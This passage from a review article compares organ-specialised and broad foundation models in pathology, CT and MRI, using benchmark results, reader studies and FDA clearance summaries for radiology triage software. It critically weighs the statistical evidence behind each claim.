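| Tumour type, grade and response after surgery | 89.8 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Tumour size and invasion after surgery | 75.0 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Biomarkers and mutations after surgery | 80.9 | 79.6 | 83.0 |

BRAVE came first in every row, but its lead over the best pan-cancer model ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points. This comparison slightly understates BRAVE's advantage, because the best pan-cancer model changes from row to row and a user would not know in advance which one to pick.

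BRAVE's largest gain over Virchow2, 8.6 points, was in finding cancer in lymph node biopsies. That test had 52 patients, only about seven of whom had no cancer in the nodes, so the result could easily be chance. Much stronger evidence comes from 1,640 frozen sections (tissue frozen, cut and examined while the patient is still in surgery) at a hospital that contributed nothing to the pretraining. BRAVE scored 98.5% at detecting cancer and Virchow2 scored 95.0%, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. However, about a quarter of BRAVE's pretraining slides were frozen sections from a single hospital. Some of the gain may come from training on frozen tissue, which looks distorted in any organ.

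The paper reports statistically significant gains on 27 of the 30 tasks, based on a signed-rank test. The test needs several pairs of scores, but many of the tasks have only one test cohort, so the pairs probably came from resampling the same patients. That would make small gains look more certain than they are.

### PulmoFoundation on lung tissue

Guo and colleagues compared PulmoFoundation with four pan-cancer models (Virchow2, UNI, GigaPath and CHIEF) on 32 tasks in 53 cohorts. PulmoFoundation came first or tied for first on 48 cohorts, and was within half a point of the best model on the other five. Its lead varied greatly by task.

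| Task | PulmoFoundation (AUROC, %) | Best pan-cancer model (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer or a tumour from elsewhere, biopsy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Benign or malignant, biopsy, outside hospital | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| Four groups of cancer, biopsy | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, after surgery | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Three degrees of early adenocarcinoma, frozen section | 88.5 | 85.2 |
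| Tumour spread through air spaces | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| TTF-1, a protein marker | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| P63, a protein marker | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| Ki-67, a marker of cell growth | 87.1 | 82.5 |
| Number of mutations in the tumour | 71.2 | 69.6 |

The lead in basic diagnosis was between zero and about 3 points. All five models scored at least 99.9% on frozen sections that had left pathologists unsure. The gains were larger for some biomarkers, which pathologists normally measure with a separate chemical stain because they can't reliably read them from an ordinary slide. Guo and colleagues report improvements over Virchow2 alone of 12.2% for P63, 8.8% for grading invasive adenocarcinoma and 7.9% for detecting invasion of the lung's lining.

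The PulmoFoundation paper concludes that lung-specific training supplies fine detail that pan-cancer training misses. That is plausible, and BRAVE's largest gains also tended to be on harder tasks. But a model that already scores close to 100% can't improve much, so a similar pattern would appear even if the extra training helped equally with every task. Part of the gain also only brought Virchow2 level with its rivals. In estimating the number of mutations, PulmoFoundation improved on Virchow2 by 9.1% but beat CHIEF by only 1.6 points.

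The biomarker results also come from small test sets. PulmoFoundation's uncertainty range for P63 is 74.6% to 95.0%, which includes UNI's score. Guo and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for many comparisons, but they ran the tests on 1,000 resamples of the same patients, which understates the uncertainty. Hou and colleagues' retina tests had the same problem.

### Results on new patients

Both teams also ran their models on patients who arrived after development had finished. The predictions did not affect anyone's care.

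BRAVE's developers wanted it to identify cases so clearly benign that a pathologist could skip them. They chose a threshold that missed no cancers in their earlier data and kept it fixed for the new patients. On 882 new biopsies, 212 of them malignant, the software ruled out 76.9% of cases, and 95.3% of those were benign. Pathologists would therefore have skipped about 32 cancers, or 15% of the total. The paper describes these exclusions as safe, but few hospitals would accept that many missed cancers. On 107 frozen sections, the software ruled out 75, two of which were cancers. The AUROC on the biopsies was still 97.5%, so the problem was more the threshold than the model's ability to rank cases.

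PulmoFoundation averaged an AUROC of 92.3% across 11 tasks in 1,357 consecutive patients, all at a hospital that had also supplied its training slides. Its score for predicting spread to the lymph nodes from the main tumour fell from 97.5% in the earlier data to 84.9%. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients who had none, often because the main tumour looked aggressive.

Guo and colleagues also proposed letting clear malignant cases skip a second pathologist's review. They fixed the required precision in advance (at least 99% of flagged cases had to be malignant), but then used the new patients to pick the lowest threshold that met it. Their figures of 68.8% of biopsies flagged and no false alarms are therefore optimistic. BRAVE's results with a fixed threshold suggest that precision would fall on the next group of patients.

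### Pathologists with and without the models

In each project, eight pathologists read the same cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model's prediction on screen and once without.

| | BRAVE | PulmoFoundation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 239 | 658 |
| Accuracy without the model (%) | 88.5 | 83.2 |
| Accuracy with the model (%) | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| Gain for junior pathologists (points) | 10.0 | 12.5 |
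| Gain for senior pathologists (points) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The BRAVE figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each category. Pathologists' average time per case fell from 158 to 133 seconds with BRAVE, and their median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds with PulmoFoundation.

PulmoFoundation's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, which suggests that blind trust caused few of these errors. The other 12 changed from right to wrong. On these cases, pathologists more often rejected a correct prediction than adopted a wrong one. The prediction on screen was right in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who saw it were right in only 91.7%.

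These studies are good evidence that an accurate model helps pathologists, especially junior ones. They provide little evidence about the value of specialising, because no pathologist worked with a version built on unmodified Virchow2. If a 1.8-point difference in AUROC is typical, that version might have helped almost as much.

### What else changed besides the organ

Guo and colleagues call their comparison of PulmoFoundation with Virchow2 a "controlled ablation" that isolates the effect of lung-specific training. They argue that PulmoFoundation adds too few weights for the gain to come from a larger network. That argument is convincing, but PulmoFoundation also had more training than Virchow2, on slides that may not have been in Virchow2's training data. Some of those slides came from the hospitals that supplied the test patients.

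BRAVE's score tables give a rough idea of how much it helps to pretrain on slides from the same hospital. BRAVE's average gain over Virchow2 was 2.5 points on the seven cohorts whose sources had also supplied pretraining slides, and 1.7 on the other 55. The difference was larger in one task, predicting oestrogen receptor status from biopsies at eight outside hospitals. There the gain was 4.0 points at the one hospital that had supplied pretraining slides and averaged 0.6 at the other seven. Familiarity with a hospital's stains and scanners therefore seems to help, but it can't explain most of BRAVE's overall gain.

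The most useful control would be Virchow2 trained further on the same number of extra tiles, taken from a mixture of organs at the same hospitals, with the same training recipe. Neither team trained this model. If it matched BRAVE on breast tissue, the benefit would come from extra training or newer slides, not from concentrating on the breast.

An easier test would be to run each finished model on the other's tasks. PulmoFoundation had the same starting point as BRAVE and nearly the same training recipe, so its score on the breast tasks would show how much of BRAVE's gain depended on training with breast tissue. The laboratory has both models and both sets of test slides, so it would only have to train new heads.

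Another limitation is that the comparisons with Virchow2 used frozen encoders. In the eye benchmark by Zoellin and colleagues, models ranked quite differently after fine-tuning than when frozen. Several of BRAVE's tasks had more than 1,000 labelled patients, and fine-tuning Virchow2 directly on their data might have closed some of the performance gap.

Whether specialising a model harms its performance on other organs depends on the method. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing the correction restores Virchow2 exactly. A hospital could store one copy of the broad model and load a different correction of 2 million weights for each organ. With a correction switched on, performance on other organs could still fall, and neither project tested its model on slides from other organs. The nearest evidence is a task in which PulmoFoundation had to identify whether tumours that had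 spread to the lung came from the bowel, breast, kidney or liver. It scored 97.5% and ranked first, as it also did at two outside hospitals. It can therefore still tell these tumours apart in the lung, but its pretraining slides included such tumours.

### One model that focuses on a chosen organ

Another approach avoids making a separate version for each organ. In *OrganLens*, the user selects one of eleven organs, and a single CT model adjusts how it processes the scan to focus on that organ. Kenia and colleagues' addition separates the organs only after a frozen model has processed the scan.

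OrganLens started from a model pretrained on CT. That model processes each slice as a grid of patches, plus one extra vector, c, that summarises the slice. For each organ, OrganLens replaces c with c + αe, where e is a vector learned for that organ and α is a learned scaling factor. α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

A small decoder then estimates how much of each patch belongs to the chosen organ. The model weights each patch by this estimate when averaging the patches, and weights each slice by the organ's estimated area when averaging the slices. If the liver fills 20% of one slice and 5% of another, the first counts four times as much. The network still receives the whole slice, which avoids the loss of context that Chiu and Chen found with cropped scans. The model needs expert or machine-made outlines only during training.

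On the chest dataset CT-RATE, the heart representation detected an enlarged heart with an AUROC of 95.3%, against 91.7% for the strongest competing model. In a lung cancer screening study, the lung representation ranked patients by risk of death better than the best competitor. Its C-index, the chance of correctly ordering two patients by risk (0.5 is guessing), was 0.035 higher for deaths from respiratory disease but only 0.003 higher for deaths from lung cancer. For 16 of 17 outcomes, the representation of the matching organ did better than those of the other ten organs.

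Nearly all of OrganLens's improvement on CT-RATE came from the organ outlines, so these gains don't show that a narrower focus is enough by itself. Its coverage of eleven organs is also limited, because it learned them all from chest CT, which usually shows only part of organs such as the kidneys and intestine. Its test sets were chest scans too, so its representation of the intestine is a poor guide to how the method would work on a full abdominal scan.

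### Adding specialist outlines to a generalist

Zhang and colleagues also used outlines, but combined them with radiologists' reports. They trained their model, SuG, in three stages:

1. The model learns to outline organs, particular kinds of lesion, and lesions of any kind. The last of these is meant to help with lesions for which no expert outlines exist.
2. It keeps that training and also learns to match its features for each organ to what the report says about that organ. A language model extracts the relevant text from the report.
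3. It also learns to concentrate on the area inside its own lesion outline when it processes text about that lesion. If the report mentions no lesion in an organ, the training ignores any lesion the model has outlined there.

On abdominal CT, SuG's average AUROC was 5.2 points higher than that of the best model trained only on reports. To see how much of this gain came from simply adding lesion outlines, Zhang and colleagues adapted three existing methods to use both reports and outlines. The best of the three was only 1.8 points above the report-only model, so SuG's way of combining the two added the other 3.4. Some of those 3.4 points may reflect how well the three methods were adapted, since developers usually tune their own model more carefully.

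SuG is also less general than its full name, Super-Generalist, suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained it separately for the abdomen and the chest, each with its own reports and lesion outlines, so the experiments don't show whether one version could cover both.

Specialising a broad model in this way risks making it worse on other organs. OpenVocabCT, one of the three adapted methods, beat the best report-only model by 0.9 points on average, including by 12.4 points on the gallbladder and 11.3 on the spleen. But it scored 68.1% on lung findings that appear in abdominal scans, against 92.7% for the report-only model, and was 9 points worse on the heart. The outlines may not be the cause, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Still, the lesion outlines in this experiment covered only abdominal tumours, so a model specialised with them would be most likely to get worse on the heart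 and lungs.

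## Benchmarks that cover many organs

A hospital that buys a broad model needs to know how accurate it is on every organ, including those where specialising may have made it less accurate. Several groups have therefore tested models on many datasets. For segmentation, the standard baseline is nnU-Net, which trains a new specialist model for each dataset.

### How nnU-Net builds a specialist

In 2021, researchers at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg published nnU-Net, a procedure for building networks that follow the U-Net design. In this design, an encoder shrinks the scan in stages to gather context, and a decoder enlarges the result so that the network can label every voxel.

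The software first measures the size of the scans, the spacing of the voxels, and how much longer the voxels are in one direction than in the others. It uses these measurements to choose a common voxel size and resamples every scan to it. It then sets the size of the blocks that the network processes, the number of downsampling stages and the shape of the filters. Finally, it trains the network from random weights. In the tests by Harsy and colleagues, training ran for 1,000 rounds of 250 steps, with two blocks per step.

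If the pixels within a slice are 0.8 mm wide but the slices are 5 mm apart, a filter of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels covers 2.4 mm within the slice and 15 mm across slices, so it mixes tissue from distant places. nnU-Net can instead use 1 × 3 × 3 filters in the early layers, which cover one slice at a time, and reduce the scan's resolution only within slices until the voxels are closer to cubes.

Harsy and colleagues measured how much this fitting matters on a public set of 281 CT scans of the pancreas and its tumours, with very uneven voxels. They trained a network with a fixed design and one with a design fitted to the dataset, each with and without pretraining. The table gives the Dice scores.

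| Network design | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Fitted to the dataset | 63.7 | 67.0 |

A specialist network, with its design fitted to the dataset but no pretraining, gained 7.2 points, while pretraining without fitting the design gained 5.3. To combine the two approaches, Harsy and colleagues reshape the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. Where the nnU-Net design has a flat filter, they average the pretrained filter along the dimension being removed. Where it has more stages than the pretrained encoder, the extra stages start from random weights. Reshaping raised the score by an average of 1.2 points across 34 segmentation datasets, and the pancreas was among those where it helped most.

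### nnFoundation against nnU-Net

Harsy and colleagues, who mostly work at the same centre, include Fabian Isensee, the lead developer of nnU-Net. In September 2026 they presented two models, both pretrained by masked autoencoding on 2.1 million volumes from 125 sources. About 72% of the volumes were MRI, 27% CT and 2% PET. One is a convolutional network with 102 million weights, which applies small filters to neighbouring voxels. The other is a transformer with 674 million weights, which splits the scan into small cubes and relates each cube to all the others.

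The evaluation covers 108 tasks, including nine datasets that the team used to design the models, five sets of microscope images and 29 datasets for testing by outside partners. The main comparisons used 34 datasets for segmentation, eight for classification, five for image retrieval and two for report writing. The team tested detection on another nine, but only with nnFoundation's own networks. The table shows the average scores of both nnFoundation models, nnU-Net and four of the seven earlier models.

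| Model | Pretraining scans | Segmentation (Dice) | Classification (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, convolutional | 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Same network, from scratch | None | 70.4 | 72.9 |
| nnU-Net, default version | None | 69.6 | Not tested |
| CT-FM | 148,000 CT | 68.5 | 74.9 |
| Merlin | 15,000 CT | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| nnFoundation, transformer | 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET | 67.4 | 74.8 |
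| VISTA3D | 11,000 CT | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| Curia | 1 million CT and MRI | 63.7 | 73.9 |

None of the seven earlier models beat nnU-Net at segmentation on average, although several had looked competitive in their developers' narrower tests. nnFoundation's convolutional model beat nnU-Net by 1.9 points. About 0.8 points of that gain came from a newer, larger version of nnU-Net's network, which scored 70.4 without pretraining, and pretraining added the other 1.1.

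Without two of the 34 datasets, nnFoundation's average lead over the default nnU-Net would fall from 1.9 points to about 1. On these two, nnFoundation scored 41.2 against 21.2 for lesions in whole-body CT, and 70.9 against 56.8 for liver tumours in MRI, a dataset of only 34 scans. Most of the gain on both datasets came from the newer network, which scored 37.5 and 70.1 when trained from scratch.

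The comparison also favoured nnFoundation and nnU-Net over the earlier models, because Harsy and colleagues fitted only those two to each dataset. Without the 1.2 points from fitting, nnFoundation would have averaged about 70.3, which is still above CT-FM's 68.5 but no better than the same network trained from scratch with a fitted design. So the model pretrained on 2.1 million volumes beat a good specialist only when it was also fitted to each dataset, as the specialist was.

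Pretraining raised the convolutional model's Dice score by 7.1 points for colon cancer and 5.1 for the prostate dataset, but lowered it by 2.8 points on organs of the head and neck. On dental scans, the pretrained model scored 75.3 and CT-FM 80.8. The best model on average is often not the best for a particular organ, so a developer working on one organ would have to try several starting points.

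### Classification, where no model led clearly

The four best models at classification had average AUROCs between 73.9% and 74.9%. Each model's scores varied much more between datasets, with standard deviations from 6 to 11 points. CT-FM had the highest average AUROC and nnFoundation's transformer had the best average rank, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the test doesn't show which model is best.

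Merlin's overall average obscures a large difference between its MRI and CT results. It was well behind the leaders across the eight datasets, and its average rank on the six CT datasets was 6.5. But it ranked first among eight models on both MRI datasets, which cover the breast and the liver, although its developers trained it only on abdominal CT.

Pretraining on the same scans also had opposite effects on the two nnFoundation networks, raising the transformer's average AUROC by 8.3 points and lowering the convolutional network's by 4.8. Harsy and colleagues attribute the drop to the training method, because filling in hidden patches teaches a convolutional network local detail rather than the overall content of the scan. This result weakens any general claim that broader data improves accuracy.

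### One broad base, many specialised models

nnFoundation did not beat nnU-Net as a single model that handles every organ. For each of the 34 datasets, Harsy and colleagues took the pretrained encoder, attached a decoder with random weights, and trained the whole network on half of that dataset's scans. This produced 34 different networks, each for one set of structures. The comparison was between 34 specialists with a broad starting point and 34 specialists with none.

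Harsy and colleagues also describe their models as a starting point for specialised ones, not a replacement. As the toy model of pooling would predict, pretraining helped most when labels were scarce, adding an average of 3 Dice points across six datasets when there were only 10 training scans. It also helped at unfamiliar hospitals. In seven tests of the fine-tuned network on scans from a new source, the pretrained version averaged 74.9 and the version trained from scratch 70.4. But both lost a similar share of their accuracy, keeping 88.8% and 87.4% of their original scores.

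Image retrieval came closest to testing one unchanged model, since a frozen encoder has to find scans similar to a given scan. Merlin scored 93.4 and nnFoundation's transformer 92.1 at finding scans that match on whether a tumour is present, a difference well within the uncertainty. The two were also almost equal at writing reports for scans in Merlin's own abdominal dataset, where researchers trained a language model on top of each frozen encoder. Merlin learned from 15,000 scans together with their reports, and the reports seem to have made up for its much smaller and narrower collection.

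The study can't show whether the range of body regions mattered, because Harsy and colleagues didn't pretrain a version on only one region or one type of scan. They say they can't separate the effects of scale, variety and data cleaning. Testing each would have meant training a large model again.

### Tumours gain more than healthy organs

Roy and colleagues, from the same centre, partly answered this question by fine-tuning several pretrained networks on six datasets with 144 structures and training the same kinds of network from scratch. The table gives the change in Dice score from pretraining, calculated from their results. The first two columns are for nnU-Net networks, and the last two are for MedNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

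| Target | nnU-Net, CT of many regions | nnU-Net, MRI of many regions | MedNeXt-v1, abdominal CT | MedNeXt-v2, CT of many regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's organs (CT) | −2.2 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Knee tissues (MRI) | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Teeth and jaw (cone-beam CT) | +1.1 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Brain metastases (MRI) | +2.5 | +1.7 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| Pancreas and its tumours (MRI) | +3.0 | +2.9 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
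| Vertebrae (CT) | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Nearly all the gain was on the two datasets with tumours. On the pancreas dataset, Roy and colleagues scored the organ and the tumour separately. Pretraining raised nnU-Net's score for the tumour by about 5 points, while the larger networks gained little or nothing on the pancreas. A few hundred scans may be enough to learn a healthy organ, which looks similar in most patients, but tumours vary much more in size, shape and texture.

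The type of scan used for pretraining made little difference. After fine-tuning, the network pretrained on CT averaged 81.20 and the one pretrained on MRI averaged 81.35, though the CT network did slightly better on both MRI tumour datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the CT network was pretrained on 1,228 scans and the MRI network on 616.

The third column is the most relevant to anatomy-specific models. Pretraining MedNeXt-v1 to outline ten abdominal organs on CT raised its score for brain metastases on MRI by 3.7 points, almost as much as pretraining on many regions did for MedNeXt-v2. MedNeXt-v2 also had more than three times as many pretraining scans and a slightly different design. So a model pretrained on one region can be a good starting point for a distant organ, and much of what transfers is probably not specific to any region.

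Pretraining lowered the score on children's organs for all four networks. When Roy and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained MedNeXt-v2 with larger blocks, its score on this dataset rose to 85.6, compared with 84.8 when trained from scratch. They didn't train from scratch with the larger blocks, so some of the gain over training from scratch may not come from pretraining.

### Nineteen foundation models for the brain

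*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FOMO25, a competition that covered only the brain but tested models in much harder conditions. Sixteen teams entered 19 pretrained models and fine-tuned them separately for three tasks. The few scans used for fine-tuning came from India and the United States, and the test scans came from Denmark. In the main track, teams could pretrain only on a supplied set of 60,529 brain MRI scans. The organisers also trained two sets of specialist models from scratch, one on the same fine-tuning scans and one on Danish scans.

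| Task | Foreign training cases | Specialist, foreign scans | Specialist, Danish scans | Best pretrained model, main track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an infarct (AUROC, %) | 21 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Outlining a meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining (Dice) | 23 | 8.9 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Estimating age (average error in years, lower is better) | 200 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

Pretraining more than made up for the change of country, a strong result with such small training sets. But the Danish specialist models also had little training data: 80 scans for infarcts, 25 for meningiomas and 200 for age. The last column also shows the best of ten entries for each task, chosen after the results were known, which favours the pretrained models. The best outlines had a Dice score of 26, meaning they were mostly wrong and too inaccurate for hospital use.

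A different team won each task. The winner on infarcts had a Dice score of 0.3 on meningiomas, and its average error in estimating age was 17.6 years, worse than the specialist trained on the same scans. Masked autoencoding tended to suit segmentation, and methods that combined it with contrastive learning tended to suit classification. There was only one task of each kind, so this pattern could reflect the particular tasks.

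Teams in a second track could pretrain on any data. One entered Curia, the model trained on CT and MRI that Harsy and colleagues also tested. It came sixth of nine. Its AUROC on infarcts was 59.3%, and seven of the ten entries restricted to the brain dataset scored higher. The teams fine-tuned their models in different ways, so this is weak evidence against broad pretraining, but it does show that pretraining on a million scans doesn't guarantee an advantage on the brain.

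### MedVersa against single-task models

The models above need a separate fine-tuned network for each task. *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MedVersa, which is closer to the generalist that Moor and colleagues proposed. Rajpurkar is also the senior author of the MedVersa paper. A user types a request, and a language model processes it together with the image. If the request is for a report or an answer to a question, the language model writes the text itself. If it is for an outline or a box, the language model produces a marker that names the type of task, and the software passes the marker's numerical representation to a smaller network that draws the result. MedVersa's specialist parts are all trained together as one system.

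Its developers compared it with separate models for each task.

| Task | Single-task model | Single-task score | MedVersa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating 33 chest findings (overlap of boxes, 0 to 1) | YOLOv5 | 0.278 | 0.303 |
| Classifying 33 chest findings (F1, 0 to 1) | DAM | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| Classifying skin lesions (F1, 0 to 1) | CRCKD | 0.750 | 0.772 |

MedVersa beat nnU-Net at outlining the heart and lungs on chest X-rays, and performed similarly to it on skin lesions and four abdominal organs. On 500 chest X-ray studies from Stanford, MedVersa's F1 score was 0.734, compared with an average of 0.610 for radiologists.

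These results give limited evidence about how well a generalist model works across body regions, because eight of MedVersa's ten datasets contain chest X-rays. Most of the comparisons are therefore between a chest model that does many tasks and chest models that do one. The results do support learning several tasks together, since training on both images with outlines or boxes and images with text improved performance by 3% to 4% on average over training on either alone. MedVersa had only one dataset each for skin and abdomen, and its developers shrank the abdominal CT scans to 192 × 192 × 64 voxels to save memory, which could hide a small tumour.

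The detection scores should also be interpreted carefully because the developers had no boxes marking each disease. They instead used the box of the anatomical region where the radiologist's report placed the disease. A model could therefore score well by recognising that the left lower lung was abnormal without locating the abnormality within it.

### How an average hides a weak organ

*A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Elbakry, Sheha et al., 2026) uses abdominal CT scans of 1,254 patients from two centres, the larger of them in Cairo. The models had to recognise 53 diseases in 15 organs from scans taken without contrast dye. The correct answers came from reports on the same patients' scans with dye. Elbakry and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 760 patients from the Cairo centre. The table gives AUROC (%) on 219 other patients there and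 169 at the second centre, for the four organs with published scores and for all 15.

| Organ | Merlin, first centre | Pillar-0, first centre | M3D, first centre | Merlin, second centre | Pillar-0, second centre | M3D, second centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 74.0 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| Spleen | 61.7 | 65.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| Pancreas | 76.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 | 61.6 | 78.7 | 56.2 |
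| Kidneys | 58.6 | 63.7 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 49.9 |
| All 15 organs | 69.1 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 59.3 |

Merlin specialises in the abdomen, while Pillar-0 learned from scans of the chest, abdomen and head. They perform equally well on average across 15 organs. But Pillar-0 was better on the spleen, pancreas and kidneys at both centres, with a 17-point lead on the pancreas at the second, and Merlin was better on the liver. The average would therefore not help a hospital choose software mainly for kidney disease.

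Merlin's average at the first centre is 69.1%, but its kidney score is 58.6%, which is closer to guessing (50%) than to the average. Missing contrast explains only part of this, because the kidney score rose to just 61.0% with contrast. The published scores also leave out 11 organs, any of which could have lower scores.

An average over many organs changes little when a model fails completely on one. If a model scored 50% on one organ and 70.5% on the other 14, its average would be about 69.1%, only 1.4 points lower than if it had scored 70.5% on all of them. The gap between the four best classification models in the nnFoundation test is about that large, so it could mean that one model is slightly better on every organ or that another fails completely on one.

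An average can also make a model look slightly weak on everything when it is far behind on only a few datasets. VISTA3D trailed the default nnU-Net by an average of 3.1 Dice points over 34 datasets, but two datasets account for about 2.5 of those points. It scored 46.4 on the spleen, where nnU-Net scored 96.7, and 36.8 on lung tumours, where nnU-Net scored 70.2. On most datasets it was close to nnU-Net. The spleen is easy to outline, and every other pretrained model scored at least 95 on it, so VISTA3D's training run probably failed. Harsy and colleagues lowered the learning rate when they saw a clear failure, but that evidently didn't fix every case.

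In the same abdominal benchmark, the best fine-tuned model for report writing was CT2Rep, although it was designed for chest CT. The ranking used GREEN, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises clinical errors. CT2Rep scored 65.0 at the first centre and 40.5 at the second, against 35.0 and 26.6 for Merlin. At least for this task, the body region a model was first built for seems to matter less than its design once it has been retrained on several hundred local scans.

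### What benchmarks cannot show

All of these tests used scans that hospitals had already collected, and some simplified the problem. For classification, Harsy and colleagues cropped each scan around the target region, often with software such as TotalSegmentator, whereas software used by radiologists has to find that region itself. The tests also don't measure whether a doctor would notice the model's mistakes or whether patients would get better care.

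Benchmarks also provide little information about calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20% of them have it. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. In the abdominal benchmark, for example, M3D had an AUROC of 56.2% for the pancreas at the second centre but an F1 score of zero, so it didn't correctly flag a single case at its chosen threshold. Merlin's F1 score for the pancreas at the first centre was only 0.06, although its AUROC was 76.2%. These low F1 scores are partly due to how rare the diseases are, but the alerts would still be of little use to a clinician.

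A test of a few hundred patients includes too few rare findings to show reliably how well a model detects them. A disease that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the 219 test patients at the first centre. Even ten cases would give only a rough estimate, since a model that detects 74% of cases has a 5% chance of detecting all ten. Harsy and colleagues say they have not yet tested rare diseases or performance in different groups of patients.

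The last difficulty is overlap between the pretraining and test data, which grows with the size of the collection. Harsy and colleagues removed 88,477 volumes that matched test sets or known benchmarks. They compared digital fingerprints of the files, which normally catch exact copies but could miss cropped or resampled scans, or other scans of the same patient. Public datasets also share scans. Roy and colleagues had to drop liver scans from a spine dataset because the same scans were in the abdominal collection that two of their rival models were trained on. Undetected overlap would tend to favour the broad models, because a specialist model trained from scratch on one dataset is much easier to check.

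## Regulatory trials and use in hospitals

Most of the broad products that companies now sell in the United States are triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's reading list. Before marketing one, a company has to test it and file a summary of the results, which the FDA publishes. The companies write these summaries, which can look like the FDA's own findings. Both of Aidoc's 2026 summaries conclude by describing tools for pulmonary embolism, but neither product detects it, so the wording is probably left over from an older filing.

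### What a 510(k) study of triage software measures

The FDA's *Product Classification* defines triage software as a device that helps bring time-sensitive scans to particular clinicians sooner. The federal rule for these devices, reproduced in Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*, prohibits the software from marking a location on the original image or removing a scan from the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, including any in which the software misses disease, but those scans aren't prioritized.

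The rule asks companies to show that the device provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review. In practice, they run easier tests. Aidoc tested its eleven-finding tool on past scans from six US sites, without radiologists using it. It also measured how long notifications took to arrive, which averaged 45 seconds, against 10.7 seconds for its older aortic dissection tool. Both times are short compared with a typical wait, but neither measures how soon anyone opened the scan.

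Substantial equivalence to an existing device doesn't mean equal accuracy on the same disease. The FDA accepted Annalise's head CT tool for bleeding as the comparison device for a2z Radiology AI's first abdominal tool because the two had the same purpose and similar technology. To meet the accuracy requirement, the abdominal tool had to exceed fixed thresholds of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for bowel obstruction and free air (gas that has leaked into the abdomen), and 95% AUROC for its other five findings.

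Aidoc tested on eleven sets of 280 scans, each about half positive. The sets add up to 3,080 scans, but only 1,769 were different, so many appeared in more than one set. a2z tested all seven of its findings on the same 675 scans, from 643 patients at 12 sites, and each finding was present in 11% to 17% of the scans. In both tests, disease was far more common than it would be in an emergency department. This makes sense for measuring sensitivity, because a random sample would contain very few spleen injuries.

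However, it also makes the diseased and healthy groups differ in ways unrelated to the disease. In Aidoc's kidney injury set, men made up 74% of the positive patients with a recorded sex, compared with 39% of the negative patients. A program that flagged every man and no women would have had an AUROC of about 67%. The tool's 99.8% is far higher, so sex can't explain its result. Still, the negative scans clearly didn't come from a matched group of injured patients.

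### Why the FDA clears each finding separately

Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, wrote in *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) that "the model can be broad, but the cleared device has to be narrow." Its view that a2z's tool contains a generalist model is a guess, because a2z's summary never mentions one. But the description fits Aidoc's tool, which Aidoc built from a foundation model.

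The main argument for testing each finding separately is that accuracy on one is a poor guide to accuracy on another, even within a single product. Sensitivity in Aidoc's eleven-finding test ranged from 94.0% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injury. For a2z, specificity ranged from 88.6% for free air to 98.1% for small bowel obstruction. A single average would hide low accuracy on one finding, as it did for some organs in the multi-organ benchmarks.

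Harrison.ai asked the FDA to relax this approach in October 2025. Under its proposal, a company with one cleared product could have marketed later radiology products of certain types without a new review, if it met extra conditions such as monitoring them after sale. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) reported concern among its members that success with one device is weak evidence of success with others that cover different body areas or findings. The FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

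Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans instead of an exemption. These plans give a company advance permission for specified updates. The plan for a2z's first tool lets the company add training data, change parts of the network and accept a wider range of slice thicknesses, provided that the new version passes the same tests. The plan covers only the original seven findings, so a2z can improve those fairly cheaply but needs another application to add an eighth.

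### From single findings to bundles

Aidoc's chief product officer, Reut Yalon, says in the company's *How the CARE™ Foundation Model Will Redefine Clinical AI* that each of its older algorithms took one to two years to develop and clear. Aidoc intended its foundation model, CARE, to shorten this by reusing one pretrained model for many findings. The table shows how many findings recent products cover.

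| Cleared | Product | Scans | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | a2z-Unified-Triage | CT of the abdomen and pelvis | 7 |
| January 2026 | Aidoc CARE, body CT | CT of the chest, abdomen or pelvis | 11 |
| March 2026 | Aidoc CARE, second bundle | CT of the chest or abdomen | 4 |
| April 2026 | Ever Fortune.AI appendicitis tool | CT | 1 |
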